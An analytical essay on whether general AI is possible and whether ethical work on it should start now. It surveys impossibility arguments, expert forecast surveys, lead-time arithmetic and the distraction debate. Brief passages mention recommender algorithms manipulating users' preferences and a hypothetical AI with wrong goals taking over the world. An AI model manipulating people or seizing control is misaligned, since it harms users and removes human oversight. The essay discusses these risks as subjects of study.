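Landgrebe and Smith reach the most sweeping conclusion of these critics in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can create a mathematical model of such a system that would run on a computer. A University at Buffalo news page reports their view that engineers could not build a machine to rival even a crow's cognition.

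By a complex system they mean one that evolves, never settles into equilibrium and changes its behaviour with its context. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, base the formal part of their case on ergodicity. A process *X*(*t*) is ergodic if its average over a long time *T* along a single course approaches its average *E*[*X*] over all possible courses:

lim (*T* → ∞) (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* = *E*[*X*].

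They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth grows by 5 percent a round, so if everyone in a crowd starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds will be about $13,150. But a player who wins 50 rounds and loses 50 ends up with about 52 cents. A few enormous winners account for the average, so it is almost useless for predicting how any one player will do.

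A learning system adjusts itself to make few errors on past examples. In theory, it can be expected to do well on new examples only if they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the situations people face in life never come from a fixed distribution, so success in training does not guarantee success in the world.

The gamble also reveals a gap in this reasoning. It is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of code can simulate it perfectly and show that the player will probably be ruined. Landgrebe and Smith agree that such a simple case does not carry over to real complex systems. But since non-ergodicity alone does not prevent modelling, their argument also needs the claim that real life has too few recurring patterns to learn from. Life plainly has some, including grammar, gravity and office routine. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models exist, so the dispute becomes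 how far those models can go.

People face the same difficulty, since they also learn from a limited past. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain responds well to new situations without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. But they are also materialists, so by their own account at least one physical system can handle a non-ergodic world, even though nobody wrote down its equations first.

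William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that Landgrebe and Smith have shown general AI to be impossible only in practice and with present mathematics. He adds that general AI may not need a perfect model of the brain. Landgrebe and Smith point out that an exact simulation would require the initial state of about 10²⁶ particles, which is a good objection to copying a brain atom by atom. But healthy brains differ from one another in countless details and are all generally intelligent, so the exact state of each particle can't be essential.

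Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence from test scores. OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. It found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Leading models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith add that a bad test does not prove that an ability is missing. They also predict, with less care, that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of symbols that were absent from their training material. They published this in October 2026, a month after OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. That proof counts against their prediction, because no earlier proof existed that could have leaked into the training data.

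Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics is what they call a logic system, governed by explicit rules, and that only complex systems are beyond machines. This fits their theory but makes their prediction much narrower. If their central argument is sound, HLMI will never arrive under either definition, whatever method engineers try. Machines could still become very capable in part of human work, and Landgrebe and Smith call language models very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully.

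### Whether a machine can learn to behave like a person

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept for the sake of argument that human thought is computation. They then offer a proof that nobody can feasibly build a human-like system by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and may use any learning method, present or future. She has to find a program *A*, below a certain size, that behaves as a human might slightly more often than chance:

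Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains those a person might show in *s*. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like, random choice succeeds 5 percent of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat that rate by a margin *ε*(*n*), which may shrink as the length *n* of the situation's description grows, though not too fast. She doesn't have to produce such a program every time she tries.

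The proof works by contradiction and uses a known problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which strings of zeros and ones are each labeled 0 or 1. Either some small, fast program predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to determine which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also solve a huge family of other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

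1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples.
4. If the program beats chance, a perfect predictor must exist. If repeated attempts all fail, there almost certainly isn't one.
5. The learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be infeasible, so no such method exists.

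van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem. They infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human-like only until someone tests it rigorously.

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the mistake is in the second step. Dr. Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof requires one that works on any data a computer can generate quickly, including data that nobody could learn from, such as the output of some ciphers. A method may be able to learn human behaviour even if it can't learn from that kind of data.

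To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. The proof would then imply that computers cannot learn to classify these photographs, although they have done so since 2012. It would also imply that they cannot learn the trivial task of telling dark pictures from bright ones. Human behaviour is also highly structured. A person's chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. Learning methods have inductive biases, built-in tendencies to find some kinds of pattern more easily than others, and a suitable bias can make a structured problem tractable.

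A repaired proof would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that it is among the hard cases. It could try to do so by using the fact that people with pen and paper can carry out complicated algorithms, perhaps including ciphers. Guerzhoy replies that the written steps would then be part of the data and might make the learning easier. He claims only that the theorem does not settle whether machines can learn human behaviour, not that he has proved they can.

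His objection succeeds, and there is another problem, which is that the theorem sets the low standard of beating chance. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word replies, nearly all of them gibberish. A chatbot that answered sensibly once in a hundred tries would beat chance by a vast margin, and present chatbots do far better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues could say that short chats are small problems and that the difficulty appears as situations grow more complex. But the theorem does not establish how large a problem must be before the difficulty appears, so it cannot support their forecast about the next few decades.

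Even if the theorem were repaired, it might apply only to machines that act like people. AlphaZero became better than any human at Go without learning from human games, and a machine could likewise outperform people at every job without acting like them.

### The sceptics' examples since then

Many of these critics named things they said computers could not do. The oldest example is Dreyfus's reported claim in 1967 that a computer-driven arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), which is hostile to Dreyfus, is the source of this report.

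| Critic | Example | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, as reported by Papert | A computer-driven arm playing ping-pong | Done. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 matches against people, though it lost to all the advanced players |
| Fjelland | Passing the Turing test | Done in a five-minute version in 2025 |
| Fjelland | Explaining why it is silly to ask whose hand one holds in a handshake | Done by ordinary chatbots |
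| Fjelland | Answering a small child's causal questions | Done in conversation |
| Fjelland | The medical "super-doctor" that IBM hoped to make of Watson | Partly done. AI has beaten physicians at diagnosing simulated cases, but does not replace them in practice |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Coping with sequences absent from the training material | Done in mathematics |
| University at Buffalo, on Landgrebe and Smith | Rivalling a crow's cognition | Not shown |

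Fjelland tried the handshake question on Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won several Turing-test competitions. Mitsuku answered correctly and called the question dumb, but could not say why.

Fjelland attributed these failures to machines' lack of a body and a life in the world, but engineers have since fixed most of them without giving machines either. This does not refute his argument, but it does mean that either those tasks never needed a life in the world or text conveys more of it than he thought. The claims that have lasted best are those without an agreed test, such as Searle's claim that computers do not understand what they say.

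### Chalmers's case for the other side

In his 2010 case for superintelligence, Chalmers gives two independent arguments for the premise that human-level AI will come. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone could build the emulation. Searle would deny that it understood anything, but Chalmers replies that a system with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it had a mind. The second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. Landgrebe and Smith's objection is weaker here, because human intelligence evolved without anyone modelling a brain. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years, so its success doesn't show that engineers will need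 only centuries.

The next premise, that AI will soon surpass people, depends on how engineers build the first human-level system. Chalmers requires an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to get a more intelligent result. Having children is not extendible, and neither is brain emulation, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is a better candidate because developers have repeatedly built more capable systems by adding data and computing power.

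To get from there to superintelligence, Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent machines.

### Thorstad's doubts about rapid self-improvement

The philosopher David Thorstad attacks this last assumption in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Economists have calculated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

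Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If a tenth of the time in a research project is spent on experiments that nobody can speed up, even instantaneous thinking would make the project only ten times faster. Hardware has physical limits too, and intelligence may grow more slowly than the computing power behind it.

The figures for chips can support either side. Progress did become harder, but it continued for decades because the industry hired more researchers, and the number of machines doing research could grow much faster than a human staff. Progress speeds up if research effort grows faster than the difficulty, and slows down if it grows more slowly. For example, if each doubling of AI's ability also doubles the research it can do, a next doubling that takes 1.5 times as much research as the last one arrives in three quarters of the time, while one that takes three times as much research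 takes 50% longer. Nobody knows the true ratio, and it may change over time.

Thorstad's doubts concern what happens after machines reach human level, so they are no reason to expect HLMI to arrive later. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey seem to have shared some of these doubts, since they thought machines were unlikely to far surpass people within two years of HLMI.

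## Does ethical work on general AI depend on its being near?

Someone can reject every argument that general AI is impossible and still see no reason to work on its ethics before, say, 2050. Müller and Bostrom treated the experts' forecasts as "reason enough" to study superintelligence "before it is too late". With the unstated steps filled in, the inference runs:

1. Experts think superintelligence is likely within a few decades and quite possibly bad for humanity.
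2. Their opinion is good evidence that it is.
3. Research begun now could make a bad outcome less likely.
4. The research takes so long that people who wait may finish too late.
5. It is worth more than whatever else the same people and money could achieve.
6. So people should begin now.

Doubts about expert forecasts weaken only the claim that expert opinion is good evidence. The date when general AI is expected matters only relative to how long the research takes. A forecast of 2040 was no reason to start in 2013 if the research takes two years, but even a forecast of 2060 was a reason to start then if it takes fifty.

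Müller and Bostrom's more modest argument is that nobody knows of a compelling reason to think that progress will halt or that superintelligence will be good. This argument uses no forecast, but it does assume some real chance that superintelligence will arrive before the research is finished. If superintelligence were certain to be at least a thousand years away, nobody would have to study it today. Assuming some real chance is much weaker than assuming an even chance by 2040, and someone could do so while distrusting every survey.

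### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows on behalf of Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI. Its only question was when the fellows thought "we" would achieve superintelligence, defined in Bostrom's words as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Eighty fellows (41 percent) responded, and AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the split of their answers.

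| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni reported the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, under a headline to the effect that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and 74 of the 80 fellows had placed superintelligence there.

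Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine that the poll had not asked about a threat. Russell had taken part and answered "more than 25 years", and Bostrom thought the medians in his own survey were too early. Etzioni's reasoning would therefore count two of the people best known for worrying about superintelligence as unworried. Dafoe and Russell wrote that it would also mean ignoring the catastrophic risks of climate change. Bostrom states in his book that he is not claiming "that we are on the threshold of a big breakthrough".

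Dafoe and Russell were also right that the two surveys agree about dates. A respondent who gave the median answers in Müller and Bostrom's group of most-cited researchers saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, on the 2012 definition) by 2050, and an even chance of superintelligence within the following thirty years. She would have chosen "more than 25 years" in answer to Etzioni's 2016 question too.

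Dafoe and Russell were less careful with the fellows who answered "never", who made up a substantial minority of 25 percent. They mentioned this group only indirectly, suggesting that Etzioni could as well have written that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is "inevitable". But someone who expects a thing to happen in more than 25 years need not think it inevitable. Dafoe and Russell also recalled that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about what is far off, but, like Floridi's list of failed predictions, it can't show how often such errors happen.

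In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He repeated that claims about AI risk should rest on data and left the remaining differences for time to settle. He did not explain why a danger more than 25 years away needs no work today, which was the point in dispute.

People's opinions about when general AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be are fairly independent. The blog Slate Star Codex, discussing AI Impacts' 2016 survey, noted earlier research that found only a modest correlation between short timelines and high estimates of risk. Some of the people who most wanted research on the danger even expected a longer wait than AI scientists did. Two of them said so in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They did not think HLMI was likely in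 the next two decades, but they wanted the research to begin because they expected it to take several decades, as managing climate change does.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng has compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His remark contains two objections: that the problem is far away, and that nobody can do useful work on it yet.

Russell argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that even if a problem is distant, when to start worrying about it depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the problem arrives. He gives the example of a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. If astronomers found one, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work. Governments would begin at once because they could not know in advance how long a solution would take.

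The asteroid comparison is a poor answer to Ng's other objection, though. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit decades ahead, and everyone would know what would count as success. Nobody in 2019 knew what a general AI would be made of, and an engineer may waste her time trying to make a machine safe without knowing that.

Russell improved Ng's analogy. Companies and governments are spending enormous sums on making AI more capable, while nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. He thought a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Engineers can work on an air supply before anyone lands.

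For AI, Russell's equivalent of the air supply is the problem of giving machines the right objectives. In what he calls the "standard model", people give a machine a fixed objective, and the machine pursues it even if they got something wrong or left something out. He thinks this already happens on social media, where algorithms built to maximize clicks have learned to manipulate users' preferences. If he is right, researchers can study the fault in existing systems. But a remedy that works on a recommendation algorithm may not work on a machine that is better than its designers at finding loopholes.

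The dispute with Ng is therefore largely about whether early work can succeed, which is less settled than whether the problem matters. Prunkl and Whittlestone observe that even researchers who prioritize the risks of advanced AI disagree substantially about what to do today to prevent them.

### Lead time: a worked example

Lead time is how long ethical, technical or legal groundwork takes from its start until people can use it. It varies widely. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Governments signed a framework convention on climate change in 1992 but did not reach the Paris Agreement until 2015. Nobody knows the lead time for learning how to keep control of very capable machines, because that work is unfinished.

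Suppose it is 15 years. Someone who began in 2013 would finish in 2028. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave HLMI, as defined in 2012, a median 10 percent chance by 2022 and a 50 percent chance by 2040. If the probability rises in a straight line between those years, the chance that HLMI arrives by year *t* is

*P*(*t*) = 10% + 40% × (*t* − 2022) / (2040 − 2022).

For 2028 this gives about 23 percent. If the work begins ten years later, in 2023, it ends in 2038, and the chance that HLMI comes first is about 46 percent.

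The same calculation works with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 LEAP forecasts, which give an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists. Scaled by that figure, the forecasts imply a 20 percent chance of such agreement by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065.

| Forecast | Work begins | Work ends | Chance that the machine comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
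| Müller and Bostrom, HLMI (2012 definition) | 2013 | 2028 | 23% |
| Müller and Bostrom, HLMI (2012 definition) | 2023 | 2038 | 46% |
| LEAP, agreement that AGI exists | 2026 | 2041 | 24% |
| LEAP, agreement that AGI exists | 2036 | 2051 | 41% |

The arithmetic simplifies a good deal. It treats a group's medians as one person's beliefs and assumes that probabilities rise in straight lines, which real ones don't. LEAP's date is for agreement among panelists, so AGI itself could come earlier. The arithmetic also gives no credit for half-finished work, which might help in practice. The 46 percent includes about 12 percentage points for the possibility that HLMI arrives before 2023, when the work hasn't begun. Someone who still held the same forecast in 2023, and could see that HLMI had not arrived, would put the chance of finishing too late at about 38 percent.

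The 15-year lead time is invented, but it matters as much as the surveyed numbers. If the groundwork takes 30 years instead, the chance that work begun in 2026 comes too late rises from 24 to 48 percent, a bigger increase than ten years of delay would cause. Better estimates of the lead time would therefore help a planner at least as much as better forecasts of AGI, yet hardly any of the many surveys on AGI have covered it.

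In these examples, waiting ten years raises the risk of finishing late by about 22 percentage points in one case and about 18 in the other. These figures don't measure how much the work is worth. If the work would prevent nothing, because the problem is insoluble or because superintelligence would be harmless anyway, finishing late does no harm.

### The case for waiting

People who start early know less than those who start later, a problem the philosopher Toby Ord calls "nearsightedness" in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He imagines someone who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. It may then turn out that AI was not the greatest danger, that she worked on the wrong part of it, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. In those cases, she could have done more good by waiting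 until the danger was clearer.

In the worked example, the knowledge gained by waiting can easily outweigh the lower chance of being in time. On the LEAP figures, work begun in 2026 has about a 76 percent chance of being in time, and work begun in 2036 about 59 percent. Waiting is therefore better if ten more years of knowledge make the work at least 1.3 times as valuable. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

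He did not conclude that everyone should wait. Some kinds of work gain from an early start:

- Changing direction helps more the sooner it happens, just as a ship that is off course wastes less fuel if the crew notices early.
- Skills and organizations keep paying off once people have built them.
- Recruitment compounds. Ord thought an hour spent on building a movement early could well produce a hundred hours of work later.
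- Some research must go in sequence, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next.

Ord was least certain about research that must be done in sequence. The business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead, far less than the 15 years assumed above.

Ord used the survey of 2012–13 to decide which kind of work to do first. The median forecasts were 2040 for all respondents and 2050 for the most cited researchers. He thought the remaining 25 to 35 years or so were long enough to make specific research premature and general preparation valuable. He allowed for some early research to find out whether the risk was credible, to give the subject academic standing and to keep supporters interested. These exceptions matter a lot because nobody will produce the knowledge that makes later work better if everyone waits for it.

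Etzioni later suggested a different way of waiting, by watching for warning signs as miners watched canaries. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a set of notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the signs he proposed, including machines that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test. According to the notes, it would be too late by the time a machine passed the Turing test itself.

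Several of Etzioni's warning signs have now appeared, at least in part. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, as *Fortune* reported in November 2026, and AI has beaten physicians at diagnosing simulated cases. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test in 2025. Etzioni might reply that he meant cars that can drive anywhere and AI doctors that treat real patients. But a warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to prepare. If the ethical groundwork for general AI takes 15 years, the sign must appear at least 15 years ahead, and nobody knows how long the interval between self-driving cars and general AI will be.

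By 2026 Ord put more emphasis on the danger of waiting for certainty. His *Broad Timelines* gives a median of 2038 for "transformative" AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He expects the uncertainty to last until the events arrive, when only the crudest responses will be possible. A mayor who hears that the volcano beside her town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year can't reasonably plan as if it won't erupt, even though it probably won't. One common mistake, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, is to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

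Under a broad forecast, slow work can also be worth doing, because it may have its effect before transformative AI arrives. Ord says a book needs about five years to have an effect, and he sees a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time, so the expected value of writing one is about 80 percent of what it would otherwise be. He thinks governments and universities prepare too little for an early arrival, while people already working on AI risk may neglect projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field.

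Ord also relays the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that "short" and "long" timelines now mean something different. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines expected advanced AI in 10 to 20 years and wanted to start preparing because preparation could take that long. People with "long" timelines saw no sign that it would arrive within 30 years and thought work on controlling it was premature. Now many people with "long" timelines say 10 or 20 years. Ord's example is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median estimate for the full automation of remote work is 2045. That is within the 25 years that Etzioni called foreseeable.

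### Nordmann's objection to "if and then"

Waiting for better information makes sense only if the problem is real. Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, a critique of the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement, argues that ethicists often fail to check whether it is. An "if-and-then" statement starts with a technology that might be possible and concludes that people have a duty now. It is true that if people could ever defeat ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. But the shortened version drops the "if" and treats anyone who doubts such research today as already complicit in murder.

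Nordmann considers ethical concern a scarce resource that people should not squander on incredible futures. He also distrusts extrapolation. In 2002, paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface, and four years later they could send 40. According to the minutes of one workshop, at this rate they might communicate about as fast as people speak by 2020. Nordmann objected that controlling a device by concentrating is not the start of a trend that leads to transmitting thoughts. Dreyfus made much the same complaint about first steps in AI.

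One of Nordmann's targets was Bostrom, who had written in an essay that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rests on "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Bostrom concluded that it was important to consider the alternative. Nordmann read this as a claim that people must take seriously whatever they cannot prove impossible. He compared it to the argument that biologists should treat creationism as another unproven theory alongside evolution unless they can prove evolution beyond all doubt. He thinks whoever wants others to prepare bears the burden of proof. People called for action on global warming only after satisfying themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible.

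Nordmann overstates his case when he accuses Bostrom of treating the two outcomes as equally probable, since the passage he quotes says only that confidence in either would be unwarranted. But his complaint about the burden of proof applies quite well to Müller and Bostrom's modest argument, which also starts from the lack of a compelling reason to expect progress to halt. It applies less to their argument from the survey, because expert opinion is at least some positive evidence. Without the forecast, the case for research no longer depends on the experts being right, but it looks more like the speculation Nordmann objects to.

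He asked ethicists to look at ongoing technical developments instead of imagined ones. By that standard, his objection is weaker now than it was in 2007, because AI agents now complete freelance projects and prove famous conjectures. Nobody has shown, though, that these developments lead to general AI.

One of his other examples was the worry that links between brains and machines would invade the privacy of people's minds, and in 2024 Colorado passed a law to protect data about brain activity. Another was the idea that tiny factories assembling goods molecule by molecule would bring global abundance, but nobody has built those. Ethicists who wanted to prepare only for credible futures would have had trouble judging in 2007 which of these was more credible.

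The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the issue of speculation is a distraction. In her view, ethicists should work on whatever is most valuable, even if it is not the most current or most likely issue. Preparing for an improbable disaster can be worthwhile if the disaster would be severe enough. She argued that a rule against speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics.

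Roache's standard takes account of Nordmann's point about scarcity, since a scarce resource is best used where it does the most good. But the standard is difficult to apply to general AI, because ethicists would have to estimate the probability of a disaster and the chance that early work would prevent it, and Nordmann complains that people invent such estimates. Roache gives a good reason not to dismiss the work for being speculative, but its supporters still have to show that it would help.

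In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma that supports both sides. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, when there were few cars and engineers could have chosen another additive. By the time scientists had documented the damage to children's brains, refineries and engines worldwide depended on it. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, Algeria, stopped in 2021.

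The dilemma implies that by the time the facts are clear, acting will no longer be easy. It doesn't prove that early action is better, because early action may be aimed at the wrong thing, as Ord's nearsighted researcher discovers. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse if they prove mistaken. For general AI, this favours groundwork that would be useful under many forecasts, such as ways to test powerful systems and the legal authority to halt them. Detailed rules for one imagined machine would be much more likely to go to waste.

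### What AI researchers say about priorities

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues gave researchers a summary of Russell's concern that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They then asked whether this was an important problem, how hard it was, and how valuable it was to work on it today compared with other problems in AI.

Fifty-four percent of respondents called it a very important problem (41 percent) or among the most important in the field (13 percent). A majority also thought it harder (36 percent) or much harder (21 percent) than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

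These answers are consistent, because a problem can be important and still be a poor use of this year's effort. Some respondents may have agreed with Ng that nobody can do much about it yet, and the many who found it unusually hard had some reason to agree. Others may have thought it too distant, since the survey's combined forecast for HLMI (2016 definition) was 24 years away. Those who considered the problem as valuable to work on as others in AI still thought it deserved a place among them. Compared with 2016, respondents in 2022 rated it more important, more urgent and more difficult.

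In 2023, 70 percent of the survey's respondents said society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did at the time, compared with 68 percent in 2022 and 49 percent in 2016. When the survey asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55 percent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A researcher could hold both views if she thinks that the public fears the wrong things and that the real risks get too little study.

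The 70 percent figure does not by itself show support for starting the ethics of general AI now, because the question was much broader. The question defined safety research as any AI research aimed mainly at minimizing the potential risks of AI systems, whatever their level of ability. In 2023, half of the respondents also saw an example about biased AI, and it made no difference to their answers.

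## Does concern about general AI distract from present harms?

Early work on general AI could be useful and still be a mistake if it takes attention and money away from people AI systems already harm. This objection, the distraction argument, has several versions that differ on what is being neglected.

### What Floridi, *Nature* and Gebru object to

Floridi considers fear of superintelligence "irresponsibly distracting" from evils such as poverty and climate change. In 2022 he called it "a rich-world preoccupation" and pointed out that 2.2 billion people had no safely managed drinking water in 2019. But those people are no better off if philosophers study biased policing software instead of superintelligence, so this complaint also applies to most of AI ethics, including much of Floridi's own work. His narrower complaint is that science-fiction scenarios distract people from AI's "real challenges",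 such as harmful mistakes in how people design and use it.

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the editorial's two main complaints. The first is that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race to build AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

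The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three co-authors had made a similar charge that March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues 2023). The statement responded to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Gebru and her co-authors agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that it addressed none of the harms already under way, among which they listed the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft" and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted the people most affected to have a say in decisions about AI, including migrants who face automated border controls, workers traumatized by filtering chatbot output, and artists whose work companies had taken. They did not want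 to leave these decisions to academics, because they thought many academics depended on Silicon Valley's money.

Attention to general AI might displace four things: public concern about present harms, money and staff for research on them, laws against them, and the influence of the people who suffer them. It could reduce one of these without affecting the others. For example, money a foundation spends on research into extinction is no longer available for research into deepfakes, even if the public worries about both.

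### The argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues thought critics had made the distraction argument mostly in interviews and opinion pieces, so they wrote out its premises:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation.
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
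   - Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of present AI.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues found little support for any of the effects. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it excited investors and alarmed many other people. Executives are prominent in the AI policy debate, but executives in many industries influenced policy long before anyone discussed AI and extinction. On how companies frame the discussion, they mention that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. As for lawmakers, in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed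 one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

They also doubt the premise that links these effects to distraction, because attention and resources are not always zero-sum. Rules for present systems may also reduce later dangers. They concede some trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Overall, they find the argument's claims "largely unsupported".

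Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that Gebru's group attacked. Communications of the ACM describes the institute as campaigning against technologies that pose existential risks. The paper discloses his affiliation, and its reasoning doesn't depend on who wrote it. Some of its evidence is thin, though, since one embarrassed statement from Google is very little evidence of how a whole industry talks.

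Refuting this version of the argument also doesn't rule out distraction. The premises leave out research funding, where a trade-off seems most likely. And a lack of evidence that talk of extinction had an effect is weaker than evidence that it had none.

### Three experiments on public concern

The best evidence concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and each sample was balanced by gender and political views.

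Each participant in the treatment groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential threats, a second only about immediate harms, and a third only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in style.

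Participants then rated existential risks, benefits, and immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked whether AI would cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. They realized that this question mixed up probability and severity, so in the second they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the third they asked all of these questions.

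The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and a dash means the article gives no figure.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
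| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and, in most comparisons, slightly more worried about present harms too. The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. Distraction could explain this drop, since someone who has just read about human extinction may find job losses less serious by comparison. The drop did not recur in the larger third study. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so a small effect remains possible but a large one is unlikely.

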